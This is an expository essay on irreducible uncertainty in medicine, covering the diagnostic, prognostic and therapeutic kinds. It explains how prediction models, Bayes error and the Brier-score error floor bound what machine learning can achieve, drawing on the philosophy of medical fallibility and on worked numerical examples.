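# Irreducible Uncertainty in Medicine and the Limits of Machine Learning

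## What doctors are uncertain about and what "irreducible" can mean

Doctors routinely have to act without knowing what a patient has, what will happen next or whether a treatment will help. In *The Tenerife moment in health professions' education*, Knopfholz, Tempski and colleagues (2026) describe this uncertainty as an inherent condition of healthcare. They distinguish it from error, which is a departure from an accepted standard, and from risk, where the probabilities are known or can be estimated. Sociologists and philosophers have written about medical uncertainty since the 1950s, and engineers have tried for almost as long to build computers that reduce it. Much of the current debate over machine learning in medicine, where a computer learns rules from the records of past patients, is about whether some of that uncertainty is irreducible. People use "irreducible" in at least three ways.

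A 79-year-old woman might arrive at an emergency department struggling to breathe, with swollen ankles, a cough, a slight fever and a fifty-year history of smoking. Her heart may be pumping too weakly, so that fluid backs up into her lungs (heart failure). She may have pneumonia, or a flare-up of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lasting narrowing of the airways. She may also have two of the three at once. *Implementation of the Care Bundle*, a set of recommendations on COPD and heart failure, describes COPD and heart failure as challenging to tell apart in an emergency because they so often occur together and their symptoms overlap.

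Her doctor first faces diagnostic uncertainty, which means not knowing what condition a patient has. Prognostic uncertainty is not knowing how the condition will develop. She could be home by the weekend or dead within months. Heart failure and COPD each worsen the outlook of a patient who has the other, so doubt about the diagnosis adds to doubt about the prognosis. Therapeutic uncertainty is not knowing what a treatment will do for this patient. Corticosteroids reduce inflammation in the airways but can make the body retain fluid, which is bad for a failing heart. Even with a firm diagnosis, her doctor would not know how well a drug would work for her, because patients with the same disease respond differently to the same drug.

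Doctors often treat such patients for several conditions at once. *Acute Decompensated Heart Failure Is Routinely Treated as a Cardiopulmonary Syndrome*, a study of American hospital stays, found that slightly less than half of patients with a sudden worsening of heart failure were treated for heart failure alone, while most also got bronchodilators, antibiotics or corticosteroids within the first two days. Some of them presumably had both heart failure and a lung illness, so the figures do not directly measure doctors' uncertainty.

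A doctor's feeling of doubt does not measure how much anyone could know. Most of the trainee GPs in Germany interviewed for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* said that language models made them less uncertain, mainly by confirming what they already thought. One spoke of "a false sense of security". Doctors can feel surer without predicting better, and claims about irreducibility concern prediction.

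### From past patients to a probability

A prediction model is a rule, fitted to past patients, that turns a patient's recorded data into a probability or a category. *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* (Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical case, a woman with a suspicious ovarian tumour. Her doctor wants to know how likely it is to be malignant before deciding whether to refer her to a specialist cancer surgeon.

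The researchers started with 1,122 patients whose outcomes they knew because the patients had had surgery in Leuven, Belgium, between 1999 and 2015. They set aside 100 for testing, used the other 1,022 to generate a large synthetic set of patients with the same statistical properties, and drew training samples from that set. They had six measurements for each patient: her age, the tumour's largest diameter, the share of it that was solid, the blood level of a protein called CA125, whether both ovaries had tumours, and whether ultrasound showed blood flow in the small growths on the tumour's surface. Their preferred method was logistic regression, which multiplies each measurement by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. Training means searching for the weights that bring these numbers closest to the training patients' actual outcomes. The researchers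 then tested the trained model on the 100 patients they had set aside. A neural network that reads scans has millions of weights where this model has about ten, but it is trained and applied in the same way.

The output is a probability, such as 0.07 or 0.60. Gynaecologists commonly act when it is 0.1 or more, which makes 0.1 their decision threshold, the point above which acting is better than not acting.

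Researchers usually judge such a model by its calibration and its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 20 of every 100 women given a 20% probability of cancer will turn out to have it. The AUROC measures how well the model ranks patients. It is the share of pairs, each made up of one woman with cancer and one without, in which the woman with cancer gets the higher probability. Suppose two women with cancer get 0.8 and 0.3, and three women without it get 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. The woman with cancer has the higher probability in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect ranking.

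A model can rank patients well but be poorly calibrated, or the reverse. Halving all five probabilities would leave the ranking unchanged but make the probabilities far too low. In the Leuven data, 37% of the tumours were malignant, so a model that assigned 37% to every woman would be well calibrated overall. It would still be useless to a surgeon, because its AUROC would be 0.5, compared with about 0.92 for the real models.

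### Spread among patients, and ignorance of the best model

Two women can have identical values on all six measurements even though one has cancer and the other doesn't. Aleatoric uncertainty (from the Latin for dice) is this variation in outcomes, which remains even with the best possible model. Epistemic uncertainty is not knowing what that model is. Barreñada and colleagues found that larger samples reduced part of the epistemic uncertainty. When they refitted the same model on different samples of 400 patients, the estimates for an average test patient ranged over 22 percentage points, leaving out the most extreme 5%. With samples of 10,000, the range fell to 4 points. Larger samples did much less to reduce the epistemic uncertainty that comes from the choice of method and from differences between hospitals.

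Gruber, Schenk and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning*, give the aleatoric part a formula. Write x for a patient's recorded data and Y for the outcome. Aleatoric uncertainty is then the variance of Y among patients who share x. If Y is a yes-or-no event with probability p, that variance is p(1 − p): zero when p is 0 or 1, and largest at one half. Now suppose there is a further variable Z that nobody recorded. The variance splits in two:

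$$\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid x)=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid x,Z)\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[(\mathbb{E}[Y\mid x,Z]-\mathbb{E}[Y\mid x])^2\big]$$

The first term is the average spread that would remain after measuring Z, and the second is the spread that measuring Z would remove. The aleatoric part therefore depends on which variables x includes. Gruber and colleagues illustrate this with a die roll, which is pure chance to someone with no measurements but predictable to someone who could measure every relevant physical quantity.

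New measurements can reduce aleatoric uncertainty, as the formula shows, although many textbooks equate it with irreducible uncertainty. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that some epistemic uncertainty, which the same textbooks treat as reducible, remains no matter how much more data of the same kind one collects. Whether it can shrink depends on what kind of data one can gather. For example, a hospital that gives antibiotics to every breathless patient can add records for a decade and learn nothing about how such patients do without them.

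### Three senses of "irreducible"

Uncertainty is *irreducible given the measurements* when no model can remove it using only a fixed set of recorded variables. This is also called aleatoric uncertainty, and it sets the error floor, the lowest error any model can reach with those variables. A new test might lower that floor.

Uncertainty that is irreducible with one set of measurements may be reducible with another, as the HIV drug abacavir shows. A minority of patients have a dangerous hypersensitivity reaction to it, and a model with only age, sex and routine blood counts could not have identified them precisely. In 2002 researchers linked the reaction to a gene variant, HLA-B\*57:01. In PREDICT-1, a trial with 1,956 patients, doctors tested one group for the variant and withheld the drug from carriers. According to *Pharmacogenomics of antibacterial and antiviral therapies*, immunologically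 confirmed reactions occurred in 2.7% of the untested group and in none of the tested group.

Yet the test did not remove all the uncertainty. *Parsing interindividual drug variability* reports from the same trial that only 47.9% of carriers would react. If 6% of patients carry the variant, the variance in whether a patient reacts is about 0.028 before the test. After it, non-carriers contribute nothing and carriers contribute 0.06 × 0.479 × 0.521, or about 0.015, so the test removes a little under half of the variance. It could still prevent every confirmed reaction because doctors kept the drug from all carriers, including the half who would have tolerated it. They did not need to predict which carriers would react.

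Uncertainty is *irreducible in practice* when the only measurements that would remove it are infeasible or unethical. Alzheimer's disease was long an example because a definitive diagnosis required an autopsy. Even in specialist centres, doctors' diagnoses of living patients were right only about 70% of the time, according to *From clinical judgment to biology*. The protein deposits that define the disease were present in the living brain, so complete knowledge of the patient would have included them. But doctors would not remove brain tissue to diagnose an ordinary case of memory loss.

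What is irreducible in this sense changes as new tests become available. For Alzheimer's disease, brain scans and spinal fluid tests came first, then blood tests. In *Evaluation of the prospective use of blood biomarkers for Alzheimer’s disease*, one blood test reached an AUROC of 0.97 among primary care patients with early cognitive symptoms. Researchers treated the result of a spinal fluid test, not an autopsy, as the truth. A positive result also doesn't show that the deposits are causing the patient's symptoms, since autopsies often show several diseases in one brain. Still, a blood sample can now reveal much of what doctors could not find out a generation ago.

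Uncertainty is *irreducible in principle* when it would remain even with complete knowledge of the patient and the surroundings. The clearest case comes from physics. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, contrast a die roll, whose randomness disappears once a model tracks enough detail, with radioactive decay, which standard quantum mechanics treats as random by physical law. Doctors use radioactive iodine to treat an overactive thyroid, and nobody could ever predict when a particular atom of it will decay. But a dose holds trillions of atoms, half of which decay in about eight days, so the decay of the dose as a whole is highly predictable. Chance at the atomic scale makes a patient's outcome irreducibly uncertain only if its effects don't average out, and they might not when a single mutation in a single cell starts a disease.

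Uncertainty that is irreducible in principle is also irreducible in practice, and uncertainty that is irreducible in practice is also irreducible given the measurements doctors actually have. The reverse does not hold, and much confusion comes from assuming that it does, as when someone concludes that a disease is random because a model has stopped improving.

### Fox's wards and the hope in machines

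The sociologist Renée Fox did more than most to make medical uncertainty a subject of study. From 1951 to 1954 Fox observed Ward F-Second, a research ward at the Peter Bent Brigham Hospital in Boston whose doctors worked on the early artificial kidney and carried out the first kidney transplants. Fox (1980) recalls in *The Evolution of Medical Uncertainty* that the doctors joked constantly and bet on diagnoses, experiments and even whether a patient would live. Fox then spent five years among medical students at Cornell and described their education as "training for uncertainty". The students learned to recognise three types of uncertainty: their own incomplete mastery of medical knowledge, the limits of that knowledge, and the difficulty of telling which of the two they faced.

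A machine with perfect recall of the medical literature could in theory remove the student's own ignorance, and with it the difficulty of telling that ignorance from the field's. It would not by itself extend medical knowledge. Fox also noticed that progress creates new doubts. Once doctors could bring childhood leukaemia into complete remission, they had to ask whether the child was cured, and the tests of the 1970s could not distinguish a cure from low levels of remaining disease. Fieldwork like this is good evidence that uncertainty persists and that doctors learn to live with it, but it cannot show that any of it is irreducible in principle. The philosophers Samuel Gorovitz and Alasdair MacIntyre came closer to that stronger claim in the 1970s, when they argued that knowledge of an individual patient is always incomplete.

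People hoped to escape doctors' fallible judgement before computers existed. The historian Stanley Joel Reiser, whom Cabitza, Ciucci and Rasoini (2017) quote in *A giant with feet of clay*, wrote that people credited the automated instruments of the mid-nineteenth century with "purging from health care the distortions of subjective human opinion". The latest form of this hope is software such as Microsoft's diagnostic system MAI-DxO. In a peer-reviewed simulation, it beat generalist physicians and chose tests with lower estimated costs, according to International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026). Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) put its score at 83% of complex cases. If the system could reach answers that the physicians missed, part of their uncertainty was reducible with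 the information available. The other 17% could reflect irreducible uncertainty or the system's own shortcomings, and the score doesn't show which.

Sceptics are just as prone to switch between senses of "irreducible". *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, from September 2026, claims that training on populations and treating individuals leaves an "irreducible epistemological gap" that no technical advance can fully close, which is a claim about what is possible in principle. It also estimates that full diagnostic coverage would take 50,000 to 150,000 or more separately validated classifiers, which is a point about labour and cost, and so about practice. Learning from populations does not always leave a large gap. The abacavir test also came from population data, and it left no confirmed reactions to predict among patients without the variant.

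The question "Is medical uncertainty irreducible?" is too loose to answer unless we split it into three. The first question is which of doctors' uncertainties about a patient's diagnosis, prognosis and response to treatment are irreducible. The second is whether each of those is irreducible given today's measurements, in practice, or in principle. The third is what a model built to remove these uncertainties can still do.

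## The argument that knowledge of an individual patient is always incomplete

*Toward a theory of medical fallibility*, published by the philosophers Gorovitz and MacIntyre in December 1975, concludes that doctors would sometimes be wrong about individual patients even if medical science were complete. Gorovitz and MacIntyre wanted to explain why some damaging errors seem innocent and others blameworthy, and why medicine never eliminates either kind.

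### Ignorance, ineptitude and a third source of error

The usual view, as they describe it, allows only two sources of error. One is ignorance, meaning science has not yet discovered what the doctor needed to know. The other is ineptitude, meaning the knowledge existed but the doctor was too careless or hasty to use it. If a drug injures a patient, either pharmacologists don't yet know about the side effect or the doctor should have known better. If a surgeon makes a mistake, either the technique isn't advanced enough or the surgeon failed to learn it or use it properly.

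Gorovitz and MacIntyre thought this scheme rested on an old mistake about what science studies. Modern science kept Aristotle's idea that knowledge concerns universals (properties that many things can share) and the laws connecting them. An individual thing then matters only as a collection of properties. To predict what it will do, a scientist lists its properties and applies the laws. If the list is complete and the laws are right, the prediction can fail only through bad reasoning. Prediction models treat patients in much the same way. The Leuven ovarian cancer model, for instance, gives the same prediction for any two women with the same six values.

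Some particulars, the two philosophers' term for individual things, do fit this picture. A particular occupies a region of space, lasts through time, has boundaries and an environment, and can split into parts. Ice cubes, salt marshes, hurricanes, dolphins, cities and people all qualify, but the square root of minus two does not. Anyone can predict that an ice cube will melt if you roast it, because ice cubes differ very little in ways that interest us and the physics of melting covers nearly everything we want to know about them.

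Hurricanes are harder to predict because each has its own history and, as it moves, meets things that nobody could have listed in advance, such as melting icebergs, flocks of migrating birds or a change in the temperature of deep water. A forecaster who knew every law of physics would still not know which ones were about to matter without also predicting the polar ice cap and the Gulf Stream. But those are particulars too, and each has its own surroundings, which include the hurricane. The forecaster would eventually need all the laws of nature and a complete description of the state of the world. Perfect knowledge of one hurricane therefore requires omniscience, and Gorovitz and MacIntyre hold that the same is true of animals and people.

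They expected the objection that this is just the familiar problem of not knowing the initial conditions. They reply that the term "initial conditions" suits a laboratory, where the experimenter shuts out everything except the mechanism under study. Nobody can do that for a hurricane, or for a patient who goes home, catches a neighbour's flu and forgets to take the tablets.

Without exact laws about patients, doctors have to rely on generalizations that hold "characteristically and for the most part". An exception to one of these is no reason to drop or even revise it. The philosophers' example is the smallpox vaccine, which they say causes a dangerous and perhaps fatal reaction in one person in 1,200. In a programme for a million people, health officials could predict and budget for about 830 bad reactions, but they could not identify who would have them. "Vaccination will do this person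 no harm" is right 1,199 times in 1,200, and nobody had a better rule. A doctor who relied on it and injured a patient would have reasoned correctly and broken no standard of good practice.

Gorovitz and MacIntyre call this third source of error "necessary fallibility". They distinguish it from ignorance by imagining an "Olympian physician" who knows every general principle that medical research could ever discover. This doctor would still sometimes harm a patient, because general principles leave out what is distinctive about each person. The doctor could investigate the patient more closely, but investigations can also cause injury. An injury therefore does not prove that the doctor did anything wrong, and Gorovitz and MacIntyre wanted the law to treat malpractice and compensation as separate questions.

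### How far the argument reaches

In their conclusion they trace unavoidable error to the nature of knowledge about particulars, and say that this source of error goes deeper than the limits of the human intellect. Their argument makes a firm case that medical uncertainty is irreducible in practice, but it doesn't show that it is irreducible in principle. They accept that natural laws govern everything that happens to a hurricane, and that such laws, a person's condition and perhaps later events determine how that person reacts to a vaccine. Someone with complete knowledge of the patient and the surroundings would then make no errors. Nobody will ever have that knowledge, because the missing measurements would have to cover the whole world. Even the Olympian physician, who knows every general principle, makes errors because some facts about the patient are missing.

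Only perfect prediction requires omniscience, which also limits the force of the argument. Predicting the exact second an ice cube will disappear and the shape of its puddle would require knowledge of every draught in the kitchen, but we call ice cubes predictable because we don't care about those details. Forecasters predict the paths of hurricanes far better than they did in 1975, without tracking flocks of birds. Evidently most of the world makes little difference to where a hurricane goes over the next two days. No argument about particulars in general can settle whether most of the world also makes little difference to what happens to a patient.

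Gorovitz and MacIntyre wrote that the size of the gap between perfect prediction and the best actual prediction is an empirical question, and that the answer will vary from field to field. A vet may be fallible to a very different degree from a meteorologist. Measuring the gap requires records of failed predictions, which physicians rarely kept. The only professionals Gorovitz and MacIntyre could name who published all their failures were British horse-racing correspondents, so anyone could work out how good the best tipsters were.

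Medical researchers have since built up many such records, because every test of a prediction model on patients with known outcomes produces one. For common diseases, the models have not done well. Davey Smith (2011) wrote that epidemiologists in general do "a rather poor job" of predicting who will fall ill. He quoted a judgment from forty years earlier that nobody could state a healthy man's risk of heart disease more precisely than "about a 1 in 6 chance".

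The racing example obscures the fact that such records measure only how well the best current tipsters do, and a better tipster may come along. So a record of failures can't by itself show whether they come from necessary fallibility or from ignorance, and the smallpox example may belong under ignorance. The philosophers say that there must be unknown reasons why some people react badly to the vaccine. Doctors could have said the same about reactions to abacavir until researchers found the gene variant, which explained part of the variation. It may be impossible to predict which carriers will react, or a future test may make it possible.

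It is also unclear how many real mistakes belong in the third category. MDDUS, a British organisation that defends doctors against negligence claims, judged that the vast majority of the claims it manages probably come from failures to apply existing knowledge correctly. Claims are a skewed sample of errors, since patients are more likely to sue a doctor who seems to have been careless. Still, necessary fallibility does not excuse errors that a more careful doctor would have avoided.

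### Borderline cases and inexact measurements

Other philosophers agree that some medical error is unavoidable but give a different reason. Minogue (1982), in *Error, Malpractice, and the Problem of Universals*, reads Gorovitz and MacIntyre's 1975 theory as implying that error sometimes follows necessarily from induction, which is reasoning from past cases to new ones. Minogue thinks this has counterintuitive consequences. All empirical knowledge relies on induction, so induction alone can't explain why doctors are wrong much more often than people who predict that a heated ice cube will melt. The criticism is only partly fair, because Gorovitz and MacIntyre mainly emphasize a patient's particular history and surroundings.

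Minogue starts from the problem of universals, the question of how one general term can apply to many different things. "Asthma", for example, covers people who wheeze every night and people who cough for a fortnight each spring. Minogue follows Wittgenstein, who held that things we call by the same name may resemble each other in overlapping ways without having any single feature in common. Such a term has borderline cases as well as clear ones. Two competent doctors with the same test results can disagree about a borderline patient, and there may be no further fact to show which of them is wrong. Minogue infers that the medical profession can't be the sole judge of what counts as a medical error, and recommends legislation.

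A related account attributes the problem to inexact measurement. Even a perfect theory produces some false results when its user gives it slightly wrong values. Suppose that a disease occurred in exactly those people whose systolic blood pressure was 140 or higher, and that a doctor's readings scattered around the true value with a standard deviation of 5. A patient whose true pressure was 138 would get a reading of 140 or more, and so be falsely diagnosed, about 34% of the time. For a patient whose true pressure was 120, this would happen about three times in 100,000. The theory is complete, but mistakes are still common near the threshold. A probabilistic theory has the same problem, since a wrong reading leads to a wrong probability.

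Repeated measurement can remove at least some inexactness. If the doctor averaged 25 independent readings for the patient at 138, the scatter would fall from 5 to 1, and the chance of a false diagnosis would fall to about 2%. Taking more readings would therefore remove most of the error that was irreducible given only one.

Vagueness can leave a diagnosis uncertain even when no information is missing. However often a doctor examines the person who coughs each spring, the case stays borderline, and an omniscient observer would be no better placed to say whether it is really asthma. In *Vagueness in Medicine*, Hofmann (2021) finds vagueness in the phenomena of illness themselves, many of which have no sharp boundaries, as well as in doctors' concepts and knowledge. This makes a plausible case, without relying on physics, that some uncertainty is irreducible in principle. But the case covers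 only diagnosis, because whether a patient dies within a year is almost never borderline. Even in diagnosis, a doctor who knew everything about the cough, including which drugs would stop it, would be unsure only whether to call it asthma.

*On Medical Truth* applies similar reasoning to machines. It argues that medical knowledge and most patient data are vague and unreliable, that automating clinical decisions won't make up for this, and that misdiagnoses will therefore "remain inevitable forever", though better methods of clinical judgement could make them less frequent. The claim that misdiagnoses are inevitable is consistent with any rate above zero, whether one patient in ten or one in a million.

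### Perfect prediction and four kinds of objection

Dekkers and Mulder (2020), in *When will individuals meet their personalized probabilities?*, moved the debate from error to prediction. They say that "ultimate prediction", meaning perfect prediction of whether individual people will get a disease, is still out of reach for virtually all conditions, and they argue on pragmatic, epistemic, conceptual and ontological grounds that it will fail. They also point out that hoping for it assumes each person has an individual risk that could be discovered. Ahlbom (2020), in *Epidemiology is about disease in populations*, an editorial in the same journal, found the argument convincing. Ahlbom wrote that even if research brings ultimate prediction closer and closer, "there will always be a bit left", but did not say how much.

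The four kinds of objection differ in strength. Pragmatic objections concern cost, time and danger. Doctors will not biopsy every organ of a healthy person once a week, for example. These objections are almost certainly correct as objections to perfect knowledge, but particular versions of them go out of date quickly, as the blood tests for Alzheimer's disease show.

Epistemic objections, which concern what anyone could learn, are the strongest for practical purposes. Researchers have to learn from past patients how measurements relate to outcomes, and the more details they record, the fewer past patients match a new one. Thirty-three yes-or-no facts allow about 8.6 billion combinations (2³³), more than the number of people alive. Modellers get around this by assuming some structure. Logistic regression, for example, gives each measurement its own weight, which can be estimated from patients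 who resemble the new one only in part. But no finite set of records can prove that the assumption holds exactly for a particular patient.

Genetics illustrates the difficulty. According to the CDC blog post *The Limits of Risk Prediction* (2022), the Human Genome Project promised better prediction of people's health. For most common diseases, though, researchers found many variants with small effects rather than the few with large effects they had hoped for. A single powerful variant, like the one behind the abacavir reaction, is fairly easy to find and use. Estimating many tiny effects takes far more data, and the error in each estimate adds to the error in the total.

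The conceptual objection is that no one has a risk that is simply their own. A 60-year-old smoker belongs to the group of 60-year-olds, the group of smokers and many others, each with a different frequency of disease. For this reason Barreñada and colleagues hold that "truly individual risks do not exist", and *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem* (2010) points out that valid methods can give the same person very different risks. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to tell a patient "your risk is 12%", but a much weaker objection to the idea of perfect prediction. If every member of a group gets the disease, so does every member of its subgroups, and describing a patient in more detail doesn't change the risk. The choice of group is a problem only when predictions are imperfect, so it can't be what makes them imperfect.

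The last objection, the ontological one, is that the outcome may not be settled in advance. If chance events inside the body decide whether a tumour starts, nobody could predict it, whatever they measured. Of the four objections, only this one could show that uncertainty about a patient's future is irreducible in principle, but whether it holds is an empirical question about biology. Werndl's *Probability, Indeterminism and Biological Processes* examines whether biological processes are indeterministic as part of a wider inquiry into what probabilities in biology mean. Identical twins who develop different diseases are some evidence of something like chance, although their differences could also have causes that nobody recorded.

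### The determinist's reply

Someone who rejects the ontological objection can say that everything in the body has a cause. A complete description of the patient, together with the laws of nature, would then fix the outcome, and every medical probability would measure our ignorance. Pierre-Simon Laplace gave the classic statement of this view in the early nineteenth century, and it is still respectable. *Future-oriented chance prioritarianism* suggests that cytokine storms, in which the immune system overreacts, and heart attacks driven by cholesterol may be better understood as deterministic processes than as lotteries.

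The determinist's reply needs amending, because a description of the patient alone would not be enough. *Predictability in Contemporary Medicine* describes life as part of an open thermodynamic system, and rejects the common assumption that people with equal levels of known risk factors run a similar risk. Even two people with identical bodies would face different risks once one of them had shared a lift with someone who had flu. So the determinist must also describe the surroundings and whatever affects them, which would require the omniscience of Gorovitz and MacIntyre's hurricane forecaster. Both sides think that what happens to a patient obeys laws, and both have to admit that no doctor will ever have the complete description.

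An outcome can also be fixed in advance and still be impossible to forecast. Suppose the error in forecasting some process in the body doubled every day. To forecast it 30 days ahead to a given accuracy, a doctor would need to measure its present state about a billion times more accurately, since 2³⁰ is about 1.07 billion. If important diseases contain processes like this, their outcomes could be fixed in advance without that helping patients. If they mostly contain processes that damp errors, such as the one that keeps body temperature steady, fairly crude measurements could be enough for useful forecasts. Researchers would have to find out disease by disease which kind of process is more common.

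Even a complete record of a patient would not be enough to predict what will happen to them. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) shows that two models equally consistent with the data can disagree about only a few people. This guarantee is numerically the same if each person's record includes the position of every molecule in their body and a complete history of their life. But for the few people on whom the models do disagree, the researchers admit that they can say nothing about the true probability. A doctor with a complete record would still need to know the laws that connect it to the outcome, and the determinist's claim that such laws exist doesn't identify them.

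The determinist has a good reason to keep looking for causes. If every outcome has a cause, each failed prediction points to something nobody has measured or understood, and the next test might find it. A colleague who believes in chance would give today's patient the same probability, because, as *Future-oriented chance prioritarianism* notes, evidence-based medicine takes its probabilities from groups of patients and doesn't need to know why one patient rather than another falls ill. The two would disagree about how long to keep searching after the tests stop improving.

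## The lowest error any model can reach with given measurements

A prediction model may stop improving because it makes poor use of the patients' records, in which case a better model or more patients would help. It may also stop because the records hold no more information about the outcome, and then only a new measurement would help. As Xu, Bi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Predictability of Complex Systems*, if the best algorithm is already close to the best possible accuracy, more work on the algorithm can improve accuracy only slightly, even if that accuracy is low. A little algebra separates the two cases exactly, but finding out which one applies to a real model is much harder.

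### Splitting the error in two

Let x be a patient's recorded data, and let the outcome Y be 1 if the patient has the event and 0 if not. Let r be the true event rate among patients with the same x, and p the probability the model gives them. The squared error for one patient is (Y − p)². If p is 0.6, the error is 0.16 when the event happens and 0.36 when it doesn't. The Brier score is the average of this error over all patients.

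Nakatani and Hashimoto (2026), in *Brier-UDAM for Paired Prediction-Rule Comparisons*, derive the split by putting r between the outcome and the prediction:

$$Y-p=(Y-r)-(p-r)$$

Squaring both sides gives

$$(Y-p)^2=(Y-r)^2+(p-r)^2-2(Y-r)(p-r)$$

Now average over patients who share x. They all have the same p and the same r, so the last term becomes −2(p − r) times the average of Y − r. That average is zero, because r is by definition the average of Y among these patients. The average of (Y − r)² is r(1 − r), the variance of a yes-or-no event with probability r. Averaging over everybody then leaves

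$$\mathbb{E}[(Y-p)^2]=\mathbb{E}[r(1-r)]+\mathbb{E}[(p-r)^2]$$

The prediction p does not appear in E[r(1 − r)], so no change to the model can alter that part. It is the error floor for squared error, and it equals the aleatoric variance that Gruber and colleagues define, averaged over all patients. The other part, E[(p − r)²], is the error the model adds, and it is zero only when the model gives patients their true rate. For example, if 60 of 100 patients with the same records have the event and the model predicts 50% for all of them, the squared error is 0.25 for each patient. Of that, 0.24 (0.6 × 0.4) is the floor and 0.01 (0.1²) is the error the model adds.

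The lowest error is irreducible only for a given set of measurements. The outcome Y is what somebody recorded, so wrong labels also limit measured accuracy.

### A thousand patients

Suppose the best possible model for some disease gives 800 of 1,000 patients a 10% risk and the other 200 a 60% risk. Because it is the best possible model, these are the true rates, so 80 of the 800 and 120 of the 200 will fall ill. The floor in squared error is 0.8 × 0.09 + 0.2 × 0.24 = 0.12. A model that gave all 1,000 patients a 20% risk would be calibrated, like one that gave every woman in Leuven 37%. Its squared error would be 0.16, which is the floor of 0.12 plus a shortfall of 0.04.

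Doctors often need a yes-or-no answer. The best answer for each patient is then the more likely one, and it is wrong with probability r or 1 − r, whichever is smaller. The average of that smaller number across patients is the Bayes error, the lowest share of wrong yes-or-no answers any model can achieve. Here the best answer is "no" for the 800, which is wrong for 80 of them, and "yes" for the 200, which is wrong for another 80. The Bayes error is 16%.

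If a scan splits the 200 high-risk patients into 100 with a 90% risk and 100 with a 30% risk, the floor in squared error falls to 0.102 and the Bayes error falls to 12%. The Bayes error falls because the best answer for the patients at 30% changes from "yes" to "no". The model is now wrong about 80 patients in the low-risk group, 10 in the 90% group and 30 in the 30% group.

A blood test that only splits the 800 low-risk patients into 400 at 5% risk and 400 at 15% lowers the squared error slightly, to 0.118, but leaves the Bayes error at 16%. Both new groups are still far below 50%, so every patient gets the same prediction as before. The test would still be useful to someone who acts at a 10% risk, but not to someone who acts at 50%.

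Researchers also use balanced accuracy and AUROC, and here the scan and the blood test swap ranks again. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of ill patients the model flags and the share of healthy patients it clears. In this example, a model that always answers "no" would be right 80% of the time but have a balanced accuracy of only 0.5. *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2026) gives formulas for the best possible balanced error and the best possible AUROC in terms of r, and the last two rows here come from those formulas.

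| | Records only | Records and scan | Records and blood test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest squared error | 0.120 | 0.102 | 0.118 |
| Bayes error | 16% | 12% | 16% |
| Best balanced accuracy | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Best AUROC | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.80 |

The blood test is better by AUROC because it improves the ranking of 800 patients rather than 200. Neither test improves balanced accuracy, because the rule that maximises it flags everyone whose risk is above the overall rate of 20%, and neither test moves a patient across that threshold. Anyone claiming that a model has reached the lowest possible error therefore needs to name the measure.

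### Why no architecture can beat the floor

A model gives two patients with the same x the same p, whether it is a logistic regression with six weights or a neural network with billions. A model that adds random numbers can give them different predictions, but those numbers are unrelated to who falls ill. The algebra above assumes nothing about how the model computes p, so the lowest possible error is the same for every architecture.

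Training on more patients, or on the whole medical literature, can reduce the shortfall but not the floor. A large language model might have learned in training that a certain combination of symptoms is ominous, and so come close to r with few local patients, but it still cannot distinguish two patients whose records are identical. Comparisons between models are easy to misread when the models use different measurements. A language model given the doctor's notes has a different x from a regression on six numbers, so if its error is lower, the reason may be that the notes lowered the floor.

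*Forecastability as an Information-Theoretic Limit on Prediction* (Catt, 2026) derives a similar split for logarithmic loss, which punishes confident mistakes more heavily than squared error does. It also proves that summarising or compressing the inputs can never raise the limit on what a forecaster can achieve. If a hospital stores blood pressure only as "high" or "normal", its best possible model may perform worse, and no later computation will recover the lost detail.

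Like the unrecorded variable Z in Gruber and colleagues' formula, a new measurement changes x and splits r into several rates. Nakatani and Hashimoto show that, for the best possible predictions, the fall in squared error equals the rise in the variance of the predictions. In the example, adding the scan to the records raises the variance of the risks from 0.040 to 0.058, and this rise of 0.018 equals the drop in squared error from 0.120 to 0.102. A new measurement can never raise the lowest possible error, because the best model can ignore it. A fitted model may still do worse with the extra variable, because it has one more thing to estimate from the same patients.

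### Why the floor is hard to find

All this assumes that r is known, but nobody knows it for real patients. A medical record can show whether a patient fell ill, but not whether they had a risk of 10% or 60%.

Ebrahim (2026), in *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction*, simulated patients whose true risk r was known and checked how closely several kinds of model reproduced it. With 3,000 training patients and an event rate of 10% or 30%, three of the models gave risks close to the truth, judged by average level and spread, in 63% to 83% of samples. At an event rate of 3%, they did so in only 35% to 50%. So a model trained on a few thousand patients can easily still fall short, and outside a simulation nobody could have measured the shortfall this way.

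A calibrated model has not necessarily reached the floor, as the lazy model above shows. In *Experts Don't Cheat*, Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024) explain that a model may give heads a probability of 50% because the coin is fair, or because it cannot tell apart two coins with opposite biases. It is calibrated either way. According to *Beyond calibration* (2022), the error from failing to tell such cases apart, called the grouping loss, is much harder to estimate than miscalibration because the true probabilities are unknown. Johnson and colleagues show that two independent outcomes for each input would be enough to measure this error. Two flips of the same coin agree half the time if every coin is fair, and more often if the coins are biased. This method works for pictures that several people can label, but not for a question like "will this man die within a year?", because each patient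 has only one outcome.

If two patients have identical records and only one falls ill, no model that uses only those records can predict both outcomes correctly. In *When Identical Rows Disagree*, Deng (2026) found identical rows with conflicting labels in 147 of 690 public datasets for detecting unusual cases. Counting these conflicts, without fitting a model, gives the highest AUROC any model could reach on a dataset, and in seven datasets it was below 0.90. But this limit applies only to the sample in hand, and it is informative only when rows repeat. Medical datasets with dozens of variables contain few identical patients, and when there are none the calculation gives a maximum AUROC of 1.

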